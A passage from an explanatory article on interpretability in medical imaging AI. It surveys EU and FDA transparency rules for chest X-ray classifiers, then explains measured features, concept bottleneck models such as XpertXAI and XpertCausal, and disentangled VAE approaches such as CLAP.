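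Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system, such as the radiologist who reads the film. The provider has to enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what an overseer might take into account.

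A radiologist can look at the heart on the film and override a score of 0.83. A malfunction that shows only across many films, such as high scores for everyone on one ward, is harder to notice. Readable features would help with this, as would monitoring scores by ward, which requires no access to the model's features. The article leaves the choice of method to the provider.

A heat map would also count as an interpretation tool. Neither article sets a test of whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model used. Article 13's requirement that instructions be correct comes closest. A manual could breach that requirement by stating that the highlighted area shows why the model gave its score, but not by merely describing how to switch the heat map on.

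### The right to an explanation

Article 86, "Right to explanation of individual decision-making", lets a person ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output if they believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or rights. But it covers only the systems listed in Annex III, whereas medical devices are high-risk through Annex I.

Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts, but not diagnosis. The medical matters under essential services are eligibility for public healthcare, health insurance pricing and the triage of emergency patients. A classifier that helps a radiologist diagnose pneumonia therefore falls outside Article 86. A program that moves suspected pneumothorax cases to the front of an emergency department's queue might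 fall within it as a triage system. The Omnibus addresses such overlaps by specifying which assessment procedure applies to a product that belongs to both annexes.

Where the right applies, it covers the role the AI played and the main elements of the decision. A hospital could answer that a program had ranked the X-ray as routine and a nurse had agreed because the patient was breathing normally. The hospital wouldn't have to say which features produced the ranking. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

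Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law grants the same right. A legal commentary by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, names the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as the main law that does. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person must receive an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. This ruling comes closer to requiring a faithful explanation than anything in the AI Act, but the court also suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company can work that out even for an opaque model. The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so it rarely applies when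 a radiologist reads the X-ray and makes the diagnosis.

### Transparency in the FDA's guidance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company can sell a medical device. It states its position on explainability mostly in guidance. Manufacturers are not legally required to follow this guidance, but they usually do because the FDA reviews their applications.

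In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of guiding principles. They define transparency as how well a company communicates appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. Logic means how the device reached a result, and explainability is the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of that logic. The agencies thus treat readable reasons as a separate, conditional part of transparency, and a company that can't give the logic of a result can still follow the principles by being open about the data, the performance and the known failures.

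In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA asks companies submitting a device for review to describe the model's inputs, outputs, architecture and features, the data used to train and test it, and its performance in relevant subgroups. The FDA also suggests a model card, a short summary of such facts for users. A feature such as a measured cardiothoracic ratio is easy to describe. For a ResNet-50, a company could describe how the network learns its features from pixels, and the FDA doesn't ask in the draft for these to be replaced with features a doctor could check.

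The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the device center's work plan for the year ending September 2026, puts the final version of the guidance on its B-list, the lower of its two publication priorities. Finalizing the guidance would not make its recommendations binding.

### Software that analyzes images

The strongest US language about reasons appears in the rules on clinical decision support, software that gives health professionals recommendations about a patient. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some of this software isn't a medical device at all and needs no FDA review. It has to meet four conditions:

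1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic instrument.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

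The FDA explains the conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it reissued in January 2026. To let the professional review the basis of a recommendation, the agency recommends that the software or its labeling identify the intended patients and required inputs and describe the underlying logic and data in plain language. It also recommends that they summarize the validation results and point out relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing data. These items include both documentation and information for users, and could include readable features. But the 2022 version gave machine-learning techniques as an example of a method a developer might summarize, which suggests that describing the method could be enough.

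A chest X-ray classifier fails the first condition because it analyzes an image. It is therefore a device, and making its features readable or its basis reviewable can't exempt it. Suppose a company splits the model into two programs. One measures the heart and chest on the film, and the other turns a ratio typed in by a radiologist into a recommendation. The second program might qualify for the exemption if it met the other conditions, but the first would still need FDA review. The one US rule that rewards a company for showing its reasons therefore doesn't cover image classifiers, even readable ones.

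### What a product has to show

In September 2026 Hall reported, in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, that the FDA had cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay. The company says it is one of the first cleared chest X-ray programs derived from a foundation model. The software helps a reader detect and locate lung nodules, pneumothorax, consolidation and other abnormalities. It was cleared through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

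Hall gives no test results and mentions no readable features inside the model. Since a 510(k) review compares a device with earlier ones, the evidence for similar products is a reasonable guide. One such product is qXR-Detect, which also marks abnormalities on chest X-rays. According to summaries of FDA records by the consulting firm Innolitics, qXR-Detect's maker set the acceptance criteria for the software alone as AUROC values, and the results ranged from 0.879 to 0.958 across categories of finding.

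The company also ran a reader study with 301 cases and 18 doctors, including radiologists, emergency physicians and family doctors. With the software, the doctors' AUROC rose from 0.847 to 0.872, and their false marks fell from 0.42 to 0.33 per image. A stricter score, which gives credit only for marking an abnormality in the right place, rose from 0.69 to 0.75. All of these figures measure whether the software and its users find the disease, regardless of how the network finds it.

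For some types of software, the FDA also sets fixed requirements, called special controls. Those for DeepHealth's mammography program, Saige-Dx, as Innolitics reproduces them, include a description of the algorithm's inputs, outputs, limitations and "each major component or block". This too is a documentation requirement, and a diagram of the network's layers would seem to satisfy it.

The FDA has the most freedom when a device is the first of its kind, because it then writes new special controls. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* describes one such device, DeepView, which uses images of burns to predict which areas won't heal within 21 days. The agency required sensitivity and specificity, results for subgroups, accurate outlines of the wound, and proof that doctors judged burns better with the device than without it. The summary lists no requirement that the model's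 features be readable.

The clearance of Chest XRay therefore seems very likely to have depended on measured performance. The program's output is still partly readable, because when it marks a nodule, the radiologist can look at that spot and disagree. This lets the radiologist check the finding but not the features behind it. For example, if the program marks a pneumothorax because it has recognized a chest drain, the mark may still be in a plausible place.

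### How far the common claim is true

Regulators demand explainability in the sense of documentation and information for users. From August 2028, the EU will legally require both for new chest X-ray classifiers, unless it amends the rules again, and the FDA already expects much the same in applications. But none of the EU or US rules described here requires a classifier to compute its predictions from features a clinician can read, and the FDA has cleared products based on their accuracy and their effect on readers.

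The best remaining argument for the claim is that a European standard or court may one day adopt a stricter reading of "sufficiently transparent", like the one in the MDCG document. Until then, building a readable classifier is optional. It may make Articles 13 and 14 easier to satisfy, since a list of measurements helps a doctor interpret a score, but a company with an opaque network and a thorough manual can also expect to pass.

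## Building a classifier on features named in advance

One way to make a classifier's features readable is to choose them before training. Experts list what they would look for on an X-ray, and engineers build a model that must first identify these features and then derive the diagnosis from them. Some of the features are lengths or areas that a program can measure, while others, such as "consolidation", are judgments that a network has to learn from labeled examples.

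### Measuring the heart and lungs

Measurement begins with segmentation. A network marks every pixel that belongs to the heart or the lungs, and the marked pixels form a mask. The rest is arithmetic. *RadAgents* (2025), which describes a system for reading chest X-rays, gives this recipe for the cardiothoracic ratio:

1. Find the row of pixels on which the heart mask is widest.
2. On that row, take the distance from the leftmost to the rightmost heart pixel as the heart width.
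3. On the same row, take the distance between the outer edges of the two lung masks as the chest width.
4. Divide the heart width by the chest width and compare the result with the threshold for the view.

A readable feature needs an exact definition as well as a familiar name. The standard cardiothoracic ratio divides the width of the heart by the greatest width of the chest. Measuring the chest at the level of the heart instead can change the result. If a chest is 28 cm at its widest and 27 cm at the level of the heart, a 15 cm wide heart has a ratio of 0.54 by the standard definition and 0.56 by the other.

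Lung area comes from the same masks. The program counts the lung pixels and multiplies the count by the area of one pixel, so a million pixels measuring 0.2 mm on each side cover 400 square centimeters. The ratio is more robust because the pixel size cancels out.

A radiologist can see how the system calculates the ratio of heart width to chest width. In a worked example from *CXReasonAgent* (2026), the heart is 1,320 pixels wide and the chest is 2,400, which gives a ratio of 0.55. The system draws both widths on the X-ray as colored lines, so a radiologist who thinks a line runs past the edge of the heart can point to the mistake.

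Mistakes in automatic measurements of the cardiothoracic ratio are fairly common. In *Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Calculation and Cardiomegaly Detection using Deep Learning Approach* (Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues, 2020), radiologists accepted 76.5% of the measurements without adjustment. *A clinical evaluation study of cardiothoracic ratio measurement using artificial intelligence* (Saiviroonporn, Wonglaksanapimon and colleagues, 2022) noted that hospitals still usually had a radiologist approve each measurement.

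Pooled results look better. In *Measurement of Cardiothoracic Ratio on Chest X-rays Using Artificial Intelligence*, Kufel, Czogalik and colleagues (2024) reviewed 14 studies and found a pooled AUROC of 0.959 for cardiomegaly, although the studies differed widely. Most of the studies used manual measurement as the reference, so the figure shows that programs measure much as people do, but not that they detect truly enlarged hearts. Simkus and colleagues found that the ratio itself is a weak guide to true enlargement.

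The program must also account for the direction of the beam, since a portable AP film magnifies the heart. Grand Challenge's *CXR Cardiomegaly Detection* (2020) describes an algorithm trained only on PA films. *X-Ragent* (2026) describes a system that checks the view first and reports measurements only if the film is PA. Ranjit, Porya and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-X*, instead raised the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 for AP films, and found that misidentified views were then the main source of error.

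Ranjit and colleagues also tested how much measuring helps. They gave measuring tools to a general-purpose vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text. Without the tools, the model classified only 21% of normal hearts as normal, even with the heart and lungs outlined for it. With the tools, it classified 93% correctly and detected more of the enlarged hearts (96% against 87%). In a second test on 122 patients with an enlarged aorta confirmed by CT, the model flagged 102 without the tools and 115 with them. That test included no healthy patients, so it did not measure false alarms.

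### Feeding measurements to a classifier

One ratio is rarely enough for a diagnosis, but a classifier can combine several measurements. Ørting, Miger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Acute Heart Failure*, using chest CT scans from 4,672 patients at a Copenhagen hospital. Ready-made software outlined the heart chambers, lungs, large vessels and any fluid. The researchers used the outlines to compute volumes, diameters and densities, and they kept twelve features, including the volume of the left atrium, the share of the chest taken up by fluid, the density of the lung near its edge, and the patient's age. A boosted-trees model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, used the twelve features to estimate the probability of acute heart failure.

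The AUROC on new patients was 0.87. At the threshold the researchers chose, the model missed about half of the patients whose reports mentioned signs of heart failure. A radiologist reviewed 125 of the 126 errors and judged the model right and the original report wrong in 48 of them. This suggests that the labels were poor, but the radiologist didn't review cases where the model's output matched the report. Some of those labels may also have been wrong, so reviewing only the disagreements could raise the model's apparent score but not lower it.

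The study also shows that measured features can be less readable than they seem. A sum of many decision trees is hard to follow even when every input has a name, so the researchers used a post-hoc method, SHAP, to estimate how much each feature contributed to a patient's score. The software also drew plausible boundaries between the heart chambers on scans without contrast dye, where the real boundaries aren't visible, so a doctor would understand "left atrial volume" but couldn't check it against the scan.

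### How a concept bottleneck model works

Nobody can measure consolidation with a ruler. For findings like this, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed training a network to recognize each finding from examples. Their model has two stages:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The first stage, $g$, takes the image $x$ and outputs a score for each concept on a fixed list. The second stage, $f$, computes the diagnosis $\hat{y}$ from those scores alone. This restriction makes the list a bottleneck. If a network instead predicts the concepts and the diagnosis side by side, correcting a concept leaves the diagnosis unchanged.

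Koh and colleagues' medical example was grading arthritis on about 36,000 knee X-rays. They used ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, that radiologists use to assign the grade. The list therefore contained nearly all the information needed to predict the grade in the second stage. Pneumonia is harder because its diagnosis also depends on the patient's history, which no list of findings on the film can supply.

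Training a concept bottleneck model requires a label on every image for each concept as well as for the diagnosis. The knee X-ray collection already had these labels. For chest X-rays, labeling 11 findings on 40,000 films would take 440,000 judgments, so researchers usually extract the labels from written reports. The extra labels can partly make up for having fewer images. A concept bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the knee X-rays did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them.

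**Training the two stages.** Koh and colleagues compared three methods:

- In *independent* training, $g$ learns concepts from images, and $f$ learns diagnoses from the true concept labels. The engineers connect the two stages afterwards.
- In *sequential* training, $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from the scores that $g$ produces, mistakes included.
- In *joint* training, both stages learn at once. The training minimizes $L_Y + \lambda L_C$, where $L_Y$ is the penalty for wrong diagnoses, $L_C$ is the penalty for wrong concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter.

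With a large $\lambda$, joint training behaves like sequential training. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose concept names no longer mean anything. A low $\lambda$ also makes leakage more likely, in which a concept's score carries information about the diagnosis beyond the concept itself.

If the radiologist sees that the model has labeled an artifact as a bone spur, she can set that concept to zero, and $f$ recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's scores with the recorded values. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade on a four-grade scale.

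The training method affected how well corrections worked. Independent training gave the best results once all ten concepts were correct, because $f$ had learned from correct values, but without corrections it did slightly worse than the other methods. A joint model with $\lambda$ at 0.01 became slightly less accurate after correction. Corrections also helped less when $f$ was a weighted sum than when it was a small neural network, which is a drawback because a weighted sum is the easiest second stage to read. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

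A bottleneck may also make a model rely less on shortcuts. In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own type of scene, then changed which scene went with each species for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the concept models misidentified 48 to 50%. Many species have black wings, so birds with black wings appeared against many backgrounds and the background was a poor cue for that concept. This doesn't always hold for chest X-rays, because in the images of Zech and colleagues the hospital was a good cue for consolidation too.

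### XpertXAI

*Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) describes the most detailed attempt to have a radiologist design a chest X-ray model. It introduces XpertXAI, a concept bottleneck model that sorts PA films from MIMIC-CXR into six classes: healthy, lung cancer, pneumonia, pneumothorax, pleural effusion and cardiomegaly.

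A consultant radiologist took about 20 minutes to list the phrases that radiologists use for these conditions, and grouped them into 17 concepts. A program then searched 35,893 reports for the phrases, ignoring negated ones such as "no mass". The team trained two models independently. InceptionV3, a standard image network, learned to predict the concepts from the X-rays, and a decision tree learned to predict the class from the concepts. XpertXAI explains its prediction for each patient by showing the two highest-scoring concepts.

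Rafferty and colleagues compared these explanations with two references, one of which was the set of concepts in the patient's report. On 3,590 test films, XpertXAI's top two concepts matched the report with an F1 score of 0.84. (F1 combines the share of true items a model finds with the share of its answers that are right.) A model that learned its own concepts without a radiologist scored 0.80.

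The other reference was a radiologist, who rated explanations for 40 films with lung cancer and 20 healthy ones from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). XpertXAI scored 3 on all the healthy films and most of the cancer films, and its only reported fault was sometimes confusing masses with nodules. Three heat-map methods, applied to an ordinary network, mostly scored 0. They often highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs.

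These ratings show that a radiologist found the explanations sensible, but not that the explanations reflected how the model reached its classifications. XpertXAI lists the concepts that its first stage scores highest, whether or not the decision tree used them. If the tree classified a film as cancer only because of a mass, the explanation could still read "mass, opacities". The format also favored XpertXAI, since a radiologist had chosen its vocabulary. Nobody tested whether the network relied on the part of the image showing the mass when it reported one. The paper compared heat maps with boxes that radiologists had drawn around the disease on 921 films, but XpertXAI outputs only words, so it could not be included.

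### XpertCausal and the table of causes

In XpertXAI the calculation runs from findings to disease. In the body, the disease causes the findings. The successor model, XpertCausal, follows the causal direction and then reasons backward. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, merged the concepts into 11 and replaced cardiomegaly with cardiac failure among the six labels. They used 40,083 pairs of PA films and reports from MIMIC-CXR, and a radiologist filled in a table of which condition causes which finding:

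| Condition | Strong link | Weak link |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant finding | Unremarkable | none |
| Suspicious malignancy | Mass, nodular disease, irregular hilum or mediastinum | Opacities, pleural disease |
| Pneumonia | Pneumonitis, consolidation, infection | Nodular disease, opacities, pleural disease |
| Pleural effusion | Pleural disease | Mass, absent lung markings |
| Cardiac failure | Enlarged heart | Irregular hilum or mediastinum, opacities, pleural disease |
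| Pneumothorax | Absent lung markings | Pleural disease |

The hilum is where the airways and vessels enter the lung, and the mediastinum is the space between the lungs. The table allows 21 of the 66 possible links. Training adjusts the strengths of those 21 and keeps the other 45 at zero.

A finding can have several causes, and XpertCausal combines them with a rule called noisy-OR. Each condition that is present gets an independent chance to produce the finding, and the finding is absent only if every cause fails to produce it:

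$$P(\text{finding}) = 1 - (1-\lambda)\prod_{j\ \text{present}} (1-\eta_j)$$

Here $\eta_j$ is the strength of the link from condition $j$. The "leak" $\lambda$ is the chance that the finding appears for a reason outside the table. It is unrelated to leakage or to the $\lambda$ of joint training.

Suppose the leak for an opacity is 0.1, pneumonia has strength 0.6 and heart failure has strength 0.3. In a patient with neither disease, the chance of an opacity is 0.1. With pneumonia alone, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64. With both diseases, the chance that nothing produces an opacity is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.252, so the chance of an opacity is 0.748. Adding the leak and the two strengths instead would give 1, wrongly implying that an opacity is certain.

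To get from the finding back to the disease, the model uses Bayes' rule. Take a patient who can have only pneumonia, with a probability of 0.2 before anyone looks at the film. The chance of having pneumonia and an opacity is 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128. The chance of having an opacity without pneumonia is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Once an opacity is seen, the probability of pneumonia is

$$\frac{0.128}{0.128 + 0.08} \approx 0.62$$

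If a radiologist decides that the opacity isn't there and corrects the concept, the probability drops to 0.072/(0.072 + 0.72), or about 0.09.

The causal direction matters when a patient may have two diseases. Suppose the doctor already knows that this patient has heart failure, and the probability of pneumonia before the film is still 0.2. Heart failure alone produces an opacity with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37. The same opacity now raises the probability of pneumonia only to 0.1496/(0.1496 + 0.296), or about 0.34, because heart failure may already account for it. Doctors make this adjustment too, but a weighted sum of findings can't capture it, because an opacity adds the same amount to the pneumonia score whatever else the patient has.

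The real calculation covers all the findings and every combination of the six labels (at most 64), and it uses the network's concept probabilities instead of a yes or no. XpertCausal explains a diagnosis by showing the findings that contributed most to it, measured by how much more likely each finding is with the disease than without it. In the example with pneumonia alone, an opacity is 6.4 times as likely with the disease as without it (0.64 against 0.1). This is closer to a faithful explanation than XpertXAI's list of concepts predicted with high confidence, because the contributions are part of the calculation.

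The strengths in the example are illustrative. The radiologist rated the link from pneumonia to opacities as weak, and after training the weak links averaged 0.095. At that strength, with the same leak, an opacity would raise the probability of pneumonia from 0.20 to only 0.32. The strong links averaged 0.73, and at that strength consolidation would raise the probability to about 0.65.

### Results

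Rafferty and colleagues compared XpertCausal with XpertXAI, an ordinary InceptionV3 network, and a version of XpertCausal that learned all 66 links from the data without a radiologist's table. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and how often the condition occurred.

| Model | AUROC | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | 0.797 | 0.711 | 0.008 |
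| Same model, learned links | 0.763 | 0.685 | 0.010 |
| XpertXAI | 0.736 | 0.680 | 0.025 |
| Plain InceptionV3 | 0.683 | 0.612 | 0.038 |

The three concept models share the same first stage, so the differences between them come from the second. Part of XpertXAI's lower AUROC may come from its decision tree, because a single tree gives large groups of patients the same score and so can't rank patients within a group. XpertXAI and the version with learned links have almost the same F1, which doesn't depend on fine ranking. The radiologist's table then accounts for most of the remaining gain. But the paper gives no confidence intervals, and XpertCausal also started training from the radiologist's strengths, while the version with learned links started from uniform ones.

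Without the table, the model learned some odd links. It gave pneumothorax a strength of 0.46 as a cause of "unremarkable", and malignancy a strength of 0.34. Rafferty and colleagues take this as evidence that expert constraints are necessary. Faulty concept labels may also explain the links. Radiologists describe a film organ by organ, and a report on a collapsed lung may well describe the heart as unremarkable. If the phrase search counted such mentions, the links reflected labeling errors, and the table hides these errors without correcting them.

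The shared first stage reached an average AUROC of 0.801 across the concepts. It did best on "unremarkable" (0.907), enlarged heart (0.865) and pleural disease (0.842), and worst on consolidation (0.725) and irregular hilum or mediastinum (0.730). The three concepts with strong links to pneumonia scored only 0.725 to 0.788. A doctor who sees "pneumonia, because of consolidation" can follow the reasoning, but has good reason to check whether the X-ray really shows consolidation.

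### Weak points

The comparison with the plain network is the least convincing result. The same type of network averaged an AUROC of 0.801 on 11 concepts but only 0.683 on six diagnoses, although a program extracted both sets of labels from the same reports. One of the six diagnoses, "no relevant finding", is nearly the same as the concept "unremarkable", on which the network scored 0.907. Published classifiers also usually do better. The ResNet-50 of Baltruschat and colleagues reached 0.74 for pneumonia, one of its harder conditions, and Ranjit and colleagues report 0.868 for detecting abnormalities, though on different labels.

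In principle, a network given the whole image can do at least as well as any calculation from concept scores, because it could compute those scores itself. A gap of 0.11 in favor of the concepts therefore suggests that the plain network was poorly trained or that the extra concept labels helped. A fairer baseline would be a network trained on both the concepts and the diagnoses that can still use the whole image, as in one of Koh and colleagues' comparisons.

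The 2025 results have a similar problem. For the plain network, that paper reports a precision of 0.555, a recall of 0.731 and an F1 of 0.740. F1 can't exceed the average of precision and recall if all three are averaged over the classes in the same way, so the paper must have averaged them in different ways. XpertXAI's F1 for the diagnosis fell from 0.866 in 2025 to 0.680 in 2026 after the team changed the labels and concepts, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

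The concepts and diagnoses also overlap. "Infection" and "pneumonitis" (inflammation of the lung) are interpretations rather than findings a radiologist can point to on a film, and both are close to synonyms for pneumonia. If a report says "opacity consistent with infection", the phrase search marks "infection" as present, but the radiologist has in effect already made the diagnosis, so predicting pneumonia from that concept explains very little. "Pleural disease" is nearly as close to pleural effusion.

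The concept labels and the diagnoses come from the same reports, so their errors are correlated. If a radiologist overlooks a mass, the report mentions neither the mass nor a suspicion of cancer, and a model that also misses the mass is scored as correct on both. This could happen often, since many visible findings were missing from the reports that Fytas and colleagues checked. An independent test would need concept labels from radiologists who see only the film, and diagnoses from a source other than the report, such as a CT scan or a biopsy. Rafferty and colleagues also did not use data from a second hospital, and they included only PA films, which leaves out most patients who are too ill to stand.

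Finally, a single radiologist defined the concepts and filled in the table. Rafferty and colleagues reply that the concepts are standard and that hospitals routinely rely on one radiologist's report. That is reasonable for the list of concepts, but less so for the strengths of the links, which radiologists could easily disagree about. Several radiologists could fill in the table separately without much work, given that the original list of phrases took 20 minutes.

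De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the expert with a language model that proposed the concepts and an image-text model that labeled the images with them. They then ran a statistical search for links between the concepts, and used the language model to choose a link's direction when the data didn't determine it. On one benchmark with 17 known links, using the language model reduced the number of wrong links from 17 to 7.

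De Felice and colleagues also tried the method on chest X-rays with pneumothorax, where it was about as accurate as an opaque network. But that collection had no concept labels from radiologists against which to check the image-text model's labels. The bottleneck is also looser than Koh and colleagues', because the image sets the weights between the concepts, and information can reach the diagnosis through those weights. Even if a radiologist corrected every concept, the prediction could still depend on information they had not corrected.

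## Learning features that nobody has named

A concept bottleneck model can use only the findings that somebody listed for it, but the network that predicted knee pain better than the standard severity grade had picked up signs that nobody had listed. To find such signs, researchers can let a model learn its own features from the images, then see how each feature changes the image and give it a name. This works only if the features match something a person would name, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

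### How a variational autoencoder works

The usual tool is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an image $x$ into a short list of numbers, the latent variables $z$, and the decoder reconstructs the image from that list. A 64-by-64-pixel X-ray has 4,096 gray values. If the list has only 30 numbers, it has room for little more than the main ways in which X-rays differ, such as lung size, diaphragm height or film brightness.

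For each latent variable, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ rather than a single value. During training, the program draws a random value from that range and passes it to the decoder. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes $z$ for the image $x$, and $p(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the image given a code. Under the prior $p(z)$, the latent variables are usually independent and each follows a standard normal distribution.

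The first term rewards accurate redrawing. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from the prior. For one latent variable it equals $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$. A latent variable that carries no information about the image has $\mu=0$ and $\sigma^2=1$, so its penalty is zero. With a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.1, the penalty is 2.7. Training therefore uses a latent variable only where it improves the first term by more than the penalty.

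To find out what a latent variable stands for, researchers use a latent traversal. They encode an X-ray, change one latent variable in steps while holding the others fixed, and decode each version. If only the heart grows, they can call the variable "heart size". If the shoulders also rise and the image darkens, no single name describes the variable.

A traversal gives a feature a meaning but doesn't let a doctor check its value for a patient. A doctor can check a heart width of 15 cm by measuring it on the film, but can't do this for a "heart size" of 1.2, which has no units.

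### Why images alone do not fix the features

Suppose X-rays differ in only two ways, lung size $a$ and heart size $b$. Both are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. A VAE could learn $a$ and $b$, but it could also learn the mixtures

$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

The mixtures $u$ and $v$ each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Since $a$ and $b$ are independent normals, $u$ and $v$ are independent standard normals too, so the penalty is the same for both pairs. The images are also equally good, because a decoder can recover $a=(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $b=(u-v)/\sqrt2$ from $u$ and $v$ and draw the same picture.

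Adding a linear classifier doesn't determine whether the model learns the original features or their mixtures, because either pair can give the same predictions. Suppose the score for a disease is $2b-a$, which is high for a large heart between small lungs. In terms of the mixtures, the same score is $0.71u-2.12v$. A patient with $a=1$ and $b=2$ scores 3 either way. But traversing $u$ enlarges the heart and the lungs together, while traversing $v$ enlarges the lungs and shrinks the heart.

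Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version of this result. A disentangled representation is a code in which each latent variable depends on exactly one real factor. For any two or more independent factors $z$ that have a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ leave the joint distribution unchanged but make every entry of $f(z)$ depend on every entry of $z$. A model built on $z$ and a model built on $f(z)$ can generate exactly the same images, so no method can identify the right one from images alone, however many it uses. The result also holds for distributions that lack the normal distribution's symmetry, such as uniform distributions.

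A method therefore needs assumptions about both the model and the data. The structure of real images might still lead a method to the right features, so Locatello and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained more than 12,000 VAEs on seven collections of images with known factors, using six methods meant to encourage disentanglement, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random starts. The random start and the penalty strength affected the results more than the choice of method did, and they found no way to pick out the good runs without the true values of the factors.

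This is a serious problem for X-rays, where the true factors are mostly unknown. Someone who trains 50 VAEs may have a good one but be unable to tell which it is. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports that disentanglement scores also require known factors and don't always agree with each other. Disentangled codes also didn't reduce the number of labeled examples needed for later predictions, so the main argument for using them in medicine has to be that they are readable.

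### How disease labels can break the tie

Although labels can't choose between the two pairs through a linear classifier, they can help in another way. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ each have variance 1 among healthy patients, and that a disease doubles the variance of $a$ and triples the variance of $b$. They remain independent of each other. Among the sick, the covariance of the mixed pair is now

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u,v) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)-\mathrm{Var}(b)}{2} = \frac{2-3}{2} = -0.5$$

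A model that requires its features to be independent within each group can therefore rule out $u$ and $v$, along with almost every other rotation of the original pair. Rotating by an angle $\theta$ gives a covariance of size $\tfrac12|\sin 2\theta|$, which is zero only if the rotation just swaps the features or flips their signs.

The two variances have to change by different factors. If the disease doubled both, the covariance would be zero and the tie would remain. A change in the averages isn't enough either. If the disease made every heart larger by the same amount, $u$ and $v$ would shift but stay independent. This requirement is odd for medicine, because doctors primarily expect heart failure to enlarge the heart and give little thought to the spread of heart sizes.

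### CLAP

*Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a classifier called CLAP, for "concept learning and prediction". CLAP trains on images and disease labels, without labels for the features.

Taeb and colleagues assume that two kinds of latent variable together produce the image. Core features, $Z_c$, are those the disease changes, such as the shape of the heart or lungs. Style features, $Z_s$, such as the patient's build and the type of scanner, affect the image but are unrelated to the disease. Within each group of patients with the same labels, the core features are normally distributed and independent of each other, with means and variances that can differ between groups. The style features can depend on each other, but they are independent of the core features and have the same distribution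 in every group.

CLAP trains two VAEs at once. The encoder of the prediction VAE takes only the image as input, and a linear classifier predicts the diseases from its core features. On its own, this VAE could learn a mixed pair such as $u$ and $v$. The concept-learning VAE has an encoder that takes both the image and the labels, and a prior that requires the core features to be independent within each group. This requirement rules out the mixtures, but the encoder cannot be used for a new patient because it needs the diagnosis as an input.

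Both VAEs use the same decoder. If the third number in the code makes the decoder draw a larger heart, it does so whichever encoder supplied the number, so the two encoders have to agree on what it means. The prediction VAE thus acquires the features of the other one. After training, only the prediction VAE is needed. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLAP}} = \mathcal{L}_p + \mathcal{L}_{cl} - \lambda\rho$$

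where $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the VAE objective plus a reward for predicting the right labels, $\mathcal{L}_{cl}$ is the VAE objective given the labels, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a sparsity penalty $\rho$.

The penalty is there because nobody knows how many features the images contain. Taeb and colleagues gave the model spare capacity, with ten core and twenty style variables, and let the penalty switch off those it didn't need. For each core variable $i$, let $B_i$ be its weights at the entrance to the decoder and $C_i$ its weights at the entrance to the classifier. In the experiments the penalty was

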